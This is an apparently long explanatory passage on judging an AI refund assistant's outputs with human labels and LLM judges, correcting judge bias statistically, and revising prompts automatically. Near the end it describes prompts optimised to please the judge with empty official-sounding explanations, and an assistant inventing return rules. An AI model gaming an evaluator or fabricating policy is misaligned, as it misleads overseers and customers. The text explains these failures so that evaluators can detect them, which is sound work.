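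In one test, on the product descriptions from the EvalGen study, AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B reached a tau of 0.382 with the human grades, compared with 0.272 for a single judge using the original labelling instructions. With GPT-4o-mini on travel plans, however, AutoMetrics scored −0.034, no better than guessing, while the single judge scored 0.199.

Ryan and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 80 labels. This is consistent with the advice to collect 100 to 200, because those 80 were used to build the evaluator and a team needs more to test it. With fewer labels, some candidate measures matched the human labels by coincidence. When the researchers built an evaluator for an airline assistant from 25 tasks, the system had to discard two of its five chosen measures because higher scores on them predicted failure. They also found that evaluators built with one model did worse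 when another model ran them.

Labels for specific failure types can also produce a flawed judge. Shi and colleagues used their hand-labelled agent runs to adjust a judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, then ran it on 6,028 more runs. Across 12 failure types, its kappa with the final human labels was 0.51, compared with 0.66 between the human labellers. The judge let the researchers compare failures across 45 benchmarks, but its errors could easily account for differences of a few percentage points between models.

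### Checking judges in safety evaluations

Safety researchers use LLM judges to look for harmful or manipulative behaviour in more responses than people could read. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, checked its judge against six people. Two people labelled each of 90 responses for whether it showed a particular violation, and each person labelled 30. The judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

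By this measure the judge was nearly as consistent with people as they were with each other. But neither figure separates its missed violations from its false alarms, and missed violations are usually worse in a safety test. The agreement and kappa together imply that the less common verdict made up a little over a third of the labels, or roughly 30 of the 90 responses. If that verdict was "violation", a measured catch rate of 80% would have an interval from about 63% to 90%.

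An automated judge's good result on one criterion may not carry over to another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges in several languages and found that their consistency depended on the criterion, the language and the style of the response. When one verdict dominated, raw agreement overstated their consistency. The judges seemed better suited to clear, surface-level signs of harm than to behaviour that depends on context, so a safety team most needs hand labels for criteria that involve context.

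## Estimating the true failure rate from a few labels and an imperfect judge

Once the refund judge has been tested, the shop can run it on traces that nobody has read. Suppose it grades 1,000 more traces from the same traffic and fails 125 of them, or 12.5%. On the 100 labelled traces, the judge had a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The shop wants to know what share of its traffic the head of customer service would fail, which is probably not 12.5%.

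### Why the judge's own figure is biased

The judge's failures are a mixture of real failures that it catches and good traces that it wrongly fails:

judge's failure rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 10%, the judge catches 8 of every 10 failures and wrongly fails 5 of every 90 good traces, so it reports 13%. The false alarms push its figure up and the missed failures pull it down. The two errors cancel at only one true rate:

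false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + miss rate) = 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.20) ≈ 21.7%

Below that rate the judge reports too many failures, and above it too few.

| True failure rate | Judge's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 40% | 35.3% |

Grading more traces does not remove this bias. In a simulation, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* used a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. With 1,000 answers per test, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw figure almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

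The table also shows that the judge understates improvement. If a new prompt halves the true failure rate from 10% to 5%, the judge's figure falls only from 13.0% to 9.3%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

judge's failure rate = false alarm rate + J × true rate, where J = catch rate − false alarm rate

J, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human's. The refund judge has a J of 0.744, so a real change of 5 points appears as 3.7. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J because J doesn't depend on how common failures are and reflects how much of a real difference between systems shows up in the judge's results.

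### Two ways to correct it

Since the formula is a straight line, the shop can run it backwards:

true rate = (judge's rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)
= (0.125 − 0.056) / (0.80 − 0.056) ≈ 9.3%

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimate*, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a more general method, which doesn't require separate rates for the two kinds of error. The shop finds the difference between the human's failure rate and the judge's on the labelled traces, then adds it to the judge's rate on the unlabelled ones. The human failed 10 of the 100 labelled traces and the judge failed 13, so the difference is −3 points:

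true rate = 12.5% + (10.0% − 13.0%) = 9.5%

The two methods are more alike than they look. Both start from the human's 10% and adjust it by some multiple of the gap between the judge's rates on the two sets of traces:

estimate = 10.0% + weight × (12.5% − 13.0%)

The judge failed a slightly smaller share of the new traces than of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than the traffic as a whole. The basic prediction-powered estimate gives this difference a weight of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate in effect gives it a weight of 1/J, which is 1.34 here.

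A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the expected error. For pass/fail verdicts, the best weight depends on how much a fail from the judge raises the chance of a real failure. The human failed 8 of the 13 traces that the judge failed, but only 2 of the 87 that it passed:

weight = 1,000 / (1,000 + 100) × (8/13 − 2/87) ≈ 0.54

The first factor allows for the limited number of unlabelled traces. With this weight, the estimate is 9.7%.

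### How many labels the judge saves

The estimates are close together, but they differ in precision. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the 100 labels alone, it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 3.0 percentage points

The basic prediction-powered estimate has two sources of error, the judge's rate on the 1,000 traces and the human-minus-judge difference on the 100. The difference is +1 for the 2 missed failures, −1 for the 5 false alarms and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0691:

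√(0.125 × 0.875 / 1,000 + 0.0691 / 100) = 2.8 percentage points

The error of the tuned estimate depends on the squared correlation between the human's verdicts and the judge's, written ρ². In the running example ρ² is 0.44:

3.0 × √(1 − 0.44 × 1,000/1,100) = 2.3 percentage points

The last column of this table gives the number of human labels that would achieve the same precision without a judge.

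| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels alone | 10.0% | 3.0 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.3% | 3.6 | 69 |
| Basic prediction-powered | 9.5% | 2.8 | 112 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 9.7% | 2.3 | 167 |

At best, the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as 67 more labels would, which a person could produce in about three hours and twenty minutes at three minutes each. Even unlimited verdicts would only bring the total to the equivalent of about 179 labels. The shop still can't say much more than that the true failure rate is probably between 5% and 14%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would be worse than ignoring the judge, because its weight of 1.34 exaggerates a gap that is mostly due to chance.

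Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering of the methods holds in general for large random samples. The basic prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and no standard estimator using the same data is more precise than the tuned version. In their simulations of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, the tuned version typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the basic one.

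They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, they treated 10% of the 414 to 494 votes as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times. The tuned method's 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so even the best method saved no labels here. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

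*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found much the same on Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges it tested was accurate enough for a Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat an estimate from the same human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

With a large sample, the tuned method in theory can't do worse than the labels alone, because it can give a useless judge a weight of zero. That guarantee may not hold with few labels, because the weight itself is then uncertain. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned estimate is better than the labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels.

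With a more accurate judge that had a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the shop's 100 labels would be worth about 446. If the team can improve only one of the two rates, reducing false alarms would help more. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5.6% to 1% would make the labels worth about 270, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% would make them worth about 212.

### Planning the number of labels

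The same mathematics can tell a team how many traces to label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of labels that the team would need without a judge, n\*. If the judge grades N traces in total, including the labelled ones, the number of human labels needed is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n\* − ρ²/N)

Kim's example has a target of 200 labels and a ρ² of 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, a person has to label only 65. Having the judge grade more outputs reduces that number only slightly, because n can never fall below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this case.

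Suppose the shop wants to halve its standard error from 3.0 points to 1.5. It would need 400 labels without the judge, or about 228 if the judge grades all 10,000 conversations from a month. Even 228 is more than twice as many labels as the shop has now.

The calculation relies on a ρ² from an earlier sample, and the shop's figure of 0.44 comes from only 10 failures. If the real value is 0.30, the shop needs about 284 labels. Kim advises using a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

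*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) turns this into rules of thumb. The paper presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered corrections to averages and to nine common statistical tests. In its simulations, adding a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, on average. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. By these rules, the refund judge is just good enough.

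evalstats refuses to report corrected results from fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. These figures are too low for a product that usually works. At a 10% failure rate, 30 random traces contain only 3 failures on average, which is far too few to measure a catch rate.

Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If it agrees with the human on all 30 labels, its estimated error rate is zero, and the correction treats its verdicts as true. Arawjo suggests adding two invented examples, one missed failure and one false alarm, to the labels for each condition and disclosing this in the results.

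### Rare failures

Suppose the assistant improves until only 2% of traces fail, and the judge has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 traces, the judge catches 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly fails 49 of the 980 good traces. Only 16 of the 65 traces it fails are real failures, about a quarter, and its raw failure rate of 6.5% is more than three times the true rate.

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true failure rate if the shop knows both error rates exactly: (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 2%. But if the shop estimates from a small sample that the false alarm rate is 7%, the formula gives −0.7%, which is impossible.

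In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), Ravikumar measured how often language models recommend products, businesses or films that don't exist in a catalogue. An LLM judge put the rate for films at 0.6% to 2.7%, depending on the model, but after a Rogan-Gladen correction three of the four rates were below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having only 3 labelled examples of films outside the catalogue. The published figures are also consistent with a judge that wrongly rejected one of about 40 genuine films, which would imply a false alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the four raw rates.

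When failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimated failure rate far more than an equal error in the catch rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that, for small errors, the ratio of the two effects is (1 − true rate) / true rate, so at a 2% failure rate a one-point error in the false alarm rate has 49 times the effect. Their method keeps both rates within ranges that are plausible given the labels. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on collections of toxic comments and unsafe replies, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

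A judge can also become less useful without becoming less accurate. The squared correlation depends on the failure rate:

ρ² = J² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / [judge's rate × (1 − judge's rate)]

For a judge with an 80% catch rate and 5% false alarms, ρ² is 0.46 when 10% of traces fail but only 0.18 when 2% do. An improvement in the product can thus take the same judge from above Arawjo's recommended minimum to below the level where it is worth using. J is 0.75 in both cases. A judge with a 76% catch rate and 1% false alarms has the same J, but its ρ² is 0.45 at a 2% failure rate. J alone is therefore a poor guide to which judge will save the most labels.

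Labelling more random traces can solve this, but it takes many labels when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, a random sample of 30 traces has a 55% chance of containing no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that direct sampling found no failures for most of its rare-failure targets.

The shop can get a more precise estimate by using the judge to choose which traces to label. It could label all 65 traces that the judge failed and a random 135 of the 935 that it passed, then weight each group by its size, as with complaints. The standard error for these 1,000 traces would be about 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for 200 labels chosen at random. However, the judge passed only 4 real failures, and more than half the time none of them would be among the 135. The estimate would then be 1.6%, and the usual formula would wrongly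 treat the traces that the judge passed as free of failures.

### When the labels are not a random sample

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled traces to be a random sample of the traffic. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger standard error, but it can be the better choice because it doesn't have this requirement.

The two methods give different estimates for the shop's other judge, which checks for unexplained refusals. Its held-out set was built to contain 40 failures and 40 passes, and the judge caught 82.5% of the failures and wrongly failed 7.5% of the passes. Suppose the shop runs it on 1,000 new refusals and it fails 15% of them. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.15 − 0.075) / 0.75 = 10%. The human labelled 50% of the held-out set as failures and the judge labelled 45%, so the basic prediction-powered estimate is 15% + 5% = 20%. The 20% is wrong because the judge's misses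 outnumber its false alarms in the held-out set, where half the examples are failures, but not in the new refusals, where far fewer are.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan-Gladen for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned prediction-powered method. The recommendations apply to different situations, because Chen and colleagues assume the team picks the labelled items at random, while the other paper allows the labelled set to have a different failure rate from the outputs being evaluated.

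A balanced set gives an imprecise estimate, however. The standard error of the 10% figure is about 5.3 points, mostly because only 40 good replies determine the false alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing the labels. For these 80 labels, the rule gives about 16 failures and 64 passes, which would reduce the standard error to about 4.4 points. The usual advice to balance the held-out set is good for testing whether a judge works, but not for estimating how often the product fails.

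The Rogan-Gladen correction is also accurate only if the labelled failures are typical of failures in general. If they included too many obvious cases, the judge's measured catch rate would be too high, and the corrected failure rate would be too low.

Sometimes a team needs to know only whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into the failure rate the judge would be expected to report. If the shop will accept a true failure rate of 15%, the equivalent for the refund judge is 5.6% + 0.744 × 15% = 16.7%. The judge's 12.5% on the 1,000 traces is below this, but the margin is uncertain because the 5.6% false alarm rate was estimated from only 90 good traces. Those traces are also consistent with a rate of about 2%, which would lower the limit to 13.7%, only about one standard error above the judge's figure.

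### Comparing two versions

Teams usually want to know whether a new prompt or model is better than the old one. Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both versions saves a second round of labelling, but it works only if the error rates are the same for both.

Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels, and a third of the questions served as the labelled set. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

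| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw figures | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction magnified the resulting error because, with shared error rates, it divides the raw difference by J. With the same total number of labels, the tuned method correctly put the better model ahead, but its interval, from +5.9 to +23.7, excluded the true difference.

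Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly differed, with J at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still ranked Gemma below Qwen with high confidence when the models were practically tied. A clear difference in J is therefore a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still mislead when no clear difference appears. Checking also requires labels from both systems, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

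Even a judge that agrees well with people can distort a comparison between groups. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47 for any difference). Six language models then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged the results. On 30 essays per topic, the average agreed well with the human scores (weighted kappa 0.66). But a standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated essays on being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06.

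Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays to label. The corrected test found a difference between topics in 5% of these runs, the rate expected by chance. In separate simulations with pass/fail scores, higher kappa reduced the risk of a false finding. But even at a kappa of 0.81, uncorrected tests found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

Suppose the shop's new prompt produces shorter replies, and the judge wrongly fails 8% of the good ones instead of 5.6%. If the true failure rate is 10% under both prompts, the judge fails 13.0% of traces from the old prompt and 15.2% from the new one. With 1,000 traces from each, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and the shop might dismiss it as chance. With 10,000 from each, it is about 4.5 standard errors, so grading more traces only makes a false difference look more certain. Reusing the old error rates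 in a Rogan-Gladen correction would widen the gap from 2.2 points to 3.0. To avoid this, the shop has to label a random sample from each version and correct each version's failure rate separately.

### Keeping the correction valid

Even for a single version, the correction is only as good as the human labels, which must come from traces the team did not consult while tuning the judge. For Arawjo, tuning includes even informal changes to the prompt made after looking at disagreements.

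Editing the judge's prompt can change its error rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested different mixtures of accepted and rejected example answers in a judge's prompt. Some mixtures inflated the accuracy measured with the judge, but none lowered it. The experiment used only one judge and one answering model. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four different selections of examples.

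After changing the judge's prompt or model, the shop can run the new judge on its existing labelled traces and recalculate the correction without new human labels. A change in the assistant or its customers takes more work, because the old traces may no longer represent current traffic. If the shop starts selling furniture, for example, customers may send longer messages about delivery damage, and the judge may make different mistakes on them. The shop then needs people to label a new random sample of traces.

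## Revising prompts from labelled failures

The shop can't fix every important failure by changing the prompt. The wrong return period, for example, came from an old policy in the database. For many other failures, the prompt is the easiest thing to change. The shop can use the notes to decide what to write, then check the labels on the new replies to see whether the edit worked.

### Unstated requirements and ignored instructions

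A model can refuse a request without explaining why because the prompt never asked for explanations, or because the model failed to follow an instruction to give one. Both cases look the same in the trace, so someone has to read the prompt alongside the labeller's note to tell them apart. If the prompt contains only "Follow the returns policy and be polite", it doesn't tell the model that the shop wants refusals explained. An instruction such as "be transparent" is nearly as bad, because a model could reasonably interpret it as not covering refusals.

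When a prompt omits a requirement, the team should add it before building an evaluator for it. The edit takes a minute, whereas labelling the 100 or more examples needed for a judge takes hours, and those examples would soon go out of date. Most unexplained refusals under the old prompt occur because the prompt is missing a sentence. Once that sentence is added, the remaining failures may be of a different kind, such as refusals late in a long conversation. A judge built after the edit can use examples of the failures it will have to catch.

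If the instruction was already in the prompt, the team can make it more specific, add an example, or remove another instruction that conflicts with it, such as a strict length limit. *AI Evals* also suggests moving instructions between the system prompt, which applies to every request, and the user prompt, and measuring which placement works better. These failures often occur on some inputs and not others, so the team needs an evaluator to tell whether a change has reduced them.

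### One refusal, from note to rerun

The shop's prompt did not ask for explanations, so the first repair is an edit by hand:

| Step | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Label and note | Fail: "Right to refuse, but never tells the customer why." |
| Old instruction | "Follow the returns policy and be polite." |
| Added instruction | "When you refuse a refund, name the rule and its limit, such as 'we accept returns for 30 days'." |
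| New reply to the same request | "I'm sorry, but we accept returns for 30 days, and your order arrived 45 days ago." |
| New label | Pass |

One good reply is weak evidence that an edited prompt has fixed a failure, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the edited prompt still fails on the request 20% of the time, a single rerun has an 80% chance of passing, and five reruns have a 33% chance of all passing. The team would need 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

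Longer conversations are harder to rerun. In another failed trace, the customer asked twice why the assistant had refused. With the new prompt, the first refusal gives the reason, so the customer's recorded follow-up no longer makes sense. The team can stop the rerun at the first refusal or have someone play the customer.

A fail label applies only to the output it was given to, so each output from a revised prompt needs its own verdict from a person, a code check or an LLM judge. At three minutes per output, labelling 100 new outputs by hand takes five hours for every version of the prompt.

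### How automatic prompt revision works

Software can carry out the same cycle of testing and editing. Some early methods used only scores. OPRO, a 2023 method described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better prompt. ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced the same year, added written criticism. A model examines cases the prompt got wrong, describes the prompt's flaws, and edits the prompt to fix them. Pryzant and colleagues call this criticism a "textual gradient", after the gradients used in numerical methods to work out which way to adjust a value.

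Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed the idea further. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a small batch of training examples and record the traces.
2. Give each result a score and written feedback, such as an error message or the criterion it missed. A human grader's written reasons can also serve as feedback.
3. Show a language model the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, and ask it for a revised prompt.
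4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score does not improve.
5. Score the surviving prompt on a separate validation set and add it to a pool.
6. Choose a prompt from the pool to revise next, and repeat until the budget runs out. Return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 6, GEPA keeps prompts that do best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example. It chooses among these, favouring those that lead on many examples, so the chosen prompt may not have the best average. If one prompt handles refusals best and another handles damaged goods best, GEPA can keep both and use them to write later versions. In a test on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for a search like ProTeGi's.

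Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser, reached 58.7. The largest gain, from 38 to 69, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task. At three minutes per run, a person would need about 92 hours to label even 1,839 runs, so the method is practical only with an automatic evaluator.

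In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues at UiPath, which sells agent software, replaced GEPA's pool of prompts with a single AI agent called ReAPO. ReAPO reads up to 15 of the worst results, sorts the mistakes into types, edits the prompt and runs the whole training set again. If the score falls, the agent normally goes back to the previous version. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) also groups failures into recurring types before revising the prompt, much as a team does with its notes.

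On GEPA's six tasks, ReAPO used 4,512 runs in total where GEPA used 23,619. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the revisions, it did about as well as GEPA or better on five of them. Its training sets had only 45 to 150 examples, about as many as the shop could label. Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested both methods on business tasks, with GPT-5 as both the reviser and the model under test. These are average test scores on four of the five tasks, in per cent:

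| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on insurance claims | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| Customer-support triage | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Meeting scheduling | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 |

The gains can be large, but they vary too much between tasks for a team to count on them. GEPA's prompt for product questions did worse than the original, largely because some runs never submitted an answer. On support triage, the task closest to the refund assistant, neither method found a better prompt and both returned the original.

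### What the label contributes and what the note adds

A pass/fail label with no explanation helps an optimiser choose between prompts, even if it doesn't help write them. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared nine ways of revising prompts on five datasets, using Qwen3.5-9B. Each dataset had about 100 examples for training, 100 to 150 for choosing the final prompt, and the same number for testing. When the reviser received only the task description and the current prompt, and scores determined which of its suggestions were kept, the average test score rose by 4.5 points. A reviser given a random mix of successes and failures gained slightly less, 3.6 points. One given only failures gained 8.0 points, mainly because the score on one mathematics dataset rose from 34.0% to 67.7%.

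Scores alone are less useful when the reviser cannot guess what the task requires. Dumitrescu and colleagues had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, giving it either the full results and traces or only the average score. On HotpotQA, the revised prompts scored 68.2% with the full information and 66.8% without it. On meeting scheduling, the prompt revised with full information scored 71.1%, while the score-only prompt scored 36.1%, below the original's 51.4%. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's training had covered the public tasks but not the company's workflows. The shop's requirements are more like those workflows, because a model could not infer from a bare "fail" that refusals must state the time limit.

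Written feedback can also fail to help if it omits too much. *MoMHa* (2026) compared three kinds of feedback on a text-classification task. The best accuracy during the search was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full traces. According to the paper, the summaries probably hid which of several model calls had gone wrong. ReAPO had a similar problem on HotpotQA with the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini as reviser. It reached 68.5% when the reviser could see everything, but only 36.1% when the reviser saw each example's score and feedback without the input or trace. A note such as "the tool call failed" is therefore best kept with its trace.

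Separate scores can provide some of the same detail as a note. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, gave an optimiser either a total score alone or a total score plus a score for each aspect of the answer. The extra scores raised the test result from 82.5 to 86.3, and the optimiser reached the same validation score after about 100 runs instead of 600. A team that has labelled each failure type separately could supply this kind of feedback without writing anything more.

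The content of the note matters too. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* that language models are especially good at improving text when the feedback indicates which way to change it. A note like "should have named the 30-day limit" gives that direction, unlike "unhelpful". None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a person's notes, so the evidence that human notes help is still indirect.

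### Telling a real gain from chance

Suppose the shop takes 100 fresh requests and runs each through both the old prompt and the new one. The head of customer service labels all 200 replies in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each. The old prompt fails on 10 requests and the new one on 5.

| | New prompt: pass | New prompt: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt: pass** | 87 | 3 |
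| **Old prompt: fail** | 8 | 2 |

The failure rate has halved, but only the 11 requests whose label changed provide evidence about which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 in either direction:

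p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ = 464 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 11 tosses can produce 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time. This test is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt is better, though it may well be.

| Fail to pass | Pass to fail | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
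| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.01 |

The last two rows keep the 8 to 3 ratio. If the new prompt really fixes eight requests for every three it breaks, the shop would need about 200 requests to reach a p of 0.05 and 300 to reach 0.01. The team may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a one-sentence edit that obviously makes sense, but it should require stronger evidence before adopting a long machine-written prompt that nobody fully understands.

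The test is misleading if the team reruns only past failures. Suppose the assistant fails half the time on each of the ten failed requests. Rerunning them with the old prompt would turn about five into passes, and no passes could turn into failures because the set contains none. The failures would appear to have halved even though the prompt hadn't changed. Rerunning both prompts on a mixture of past passes and failures avoids this.

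The same prompt's score also varies between evaluations. One of the methods that Zhou and Cheng tested kept the original prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That prompt scored 66.4% when they evaluated it as the method's result and 65.3% when they evaluated it as the baseline, although each figure was an average of three runs on 150 questions. Repeating runs reduces this noise, but running 100 requests five times does not produce 500 independent results. The team can average the results for each request before comparing the prompts.

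As with a judge's prompt, the team has to choose a version first and then test it on held-out traces.

### Fixes that break other cases

The assistant's prompt can overfit, just as a judge's can. Across the nine methods that Zhou and Cheng compared, scores for following detailed instructions rose by an average of 10.7 points on the examples used to choose the prompt, but by only 2.9 on the test. On GPQA, average scores rose by 4.9 points on the examples used for choosing and fell by 1.7 on the test. On both mathematics datasets, however, scores rose more on the test than on the examples used for choosing.

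Dumitrescu and colleagues found a clearer case on customer-support triage, where an agent passes each request to one of five specialists. An instruction that corrects one misrouted request can misroute several others. In a version of the experiment that used GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent, ReAPO's revised prompt did better than the original on the training examples but worse on the test, 76.3% against 79.8%. The revisions had blurred the boundaries between the specialists' jobs, which led to repeated handovers. GEPA's revisions in the main experiment had similar faults, such as sending returns to the disputes specialist.

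Revising a prompt becomes riskier as a product improves, because more outputs already pass and could be broken. When Zhou and Cheng's reviser read only failures from GPQA, its prompt corrected 26.4% of the wrong answers but spoiled 19.6% of the right ones, which implies about 14 corrections and 19 new errors. The shop has 10 failures and 90 passes, so a prompt that fixes five failures makes no overall improvement if it also breaks five passes, or 5.6% of them.

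Showing the reviser successful cases as well as failures didn't reliably help. On the mathematics dataset with the largest gain, prompts revised from a balanced mix of the two spoiled 25.0% of the right answers, compared with 7.5% when the reviser saw only failures. Testing the revised prompt on cases that used to pass is a better safeguard. The team should also keep earlier versions, because the latest is not always the best. In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026), choosing a version by its score on held-out data improved two reported scores by 2.1 and 3.3 points over using the last one.

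For everyday prompt edits, the shop can rerun a fixed set of confirmed past failures and ordinary requests that must keep working. *AI Evals* says such sets often grow to 100 or more examples and recommends code checks where possible, because the team will run them often. The set can't replace a random sample or held-out traces, because the team picks its examples and edits the prompt in response to them.

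### Prompts that please the judge

An optimiser that relies on a judge's scores will favour prompts whose outputs the judge passes, whether or not those outputs satisfy customers. The shop's refusal judge had a catch rate of 82.5% and a false alarm rate of 7.5%. On 1,000 refusals, 100 of them truly unexplained, it would fail about 150. Suppose a revised prompt leads the assistant to write official-sounding sentences that explain nothing but that the judge often passes. The true failure rate stays at 10%, but the catch rate drops to 40%, so the judge fails only about 108 of 1,000 refusals.

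Using the old error rates to correct the judge's results makes this worse. The estimated failure rate would fall from 10% to about 4.3%, and the shop would believe it had removed more than half of the failures. Only fresh human labels on replies from the new prompt would reveal the problem.

In *VideoWeaver*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an imperfect judge can still give useful feedback for improving agents that make long videos. Their judge gave a 0 or 1 and written feedback on each criterion, and another agent used both to revise the video-making agent's instructions. On six of the seven criteria for the finished video, the judge agreed with people in only 68% to 80% of cases. People still ranked the resulting videos above those made with instructions revised without the judge's feedback. The average scores were 5.23 and 4.59 on a scale from 0 to 8.

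But the judge was a poor substitute for those human rankings. It scored videos from a different system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, higher on average than videos made with the revised instructions (0.61 against 0.58), while people preferred the latter (5.23 against 4.64). Wei and colleagues used the judge to guide revisions and people to make the final comparison, and the shop could do the same.

### Labels that go stale

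After the shop's edit, the assistant explains nearly every refusal, but it may now invent the explanation. For example, it might tell a customer that sale items can't be returned when the policy has no such rule. The refusal judge passes this reply because it names a rule, and the cases that failed before now all pass too. The old labels include few examples of invented rules because the assistant often gave no rule before the edit.

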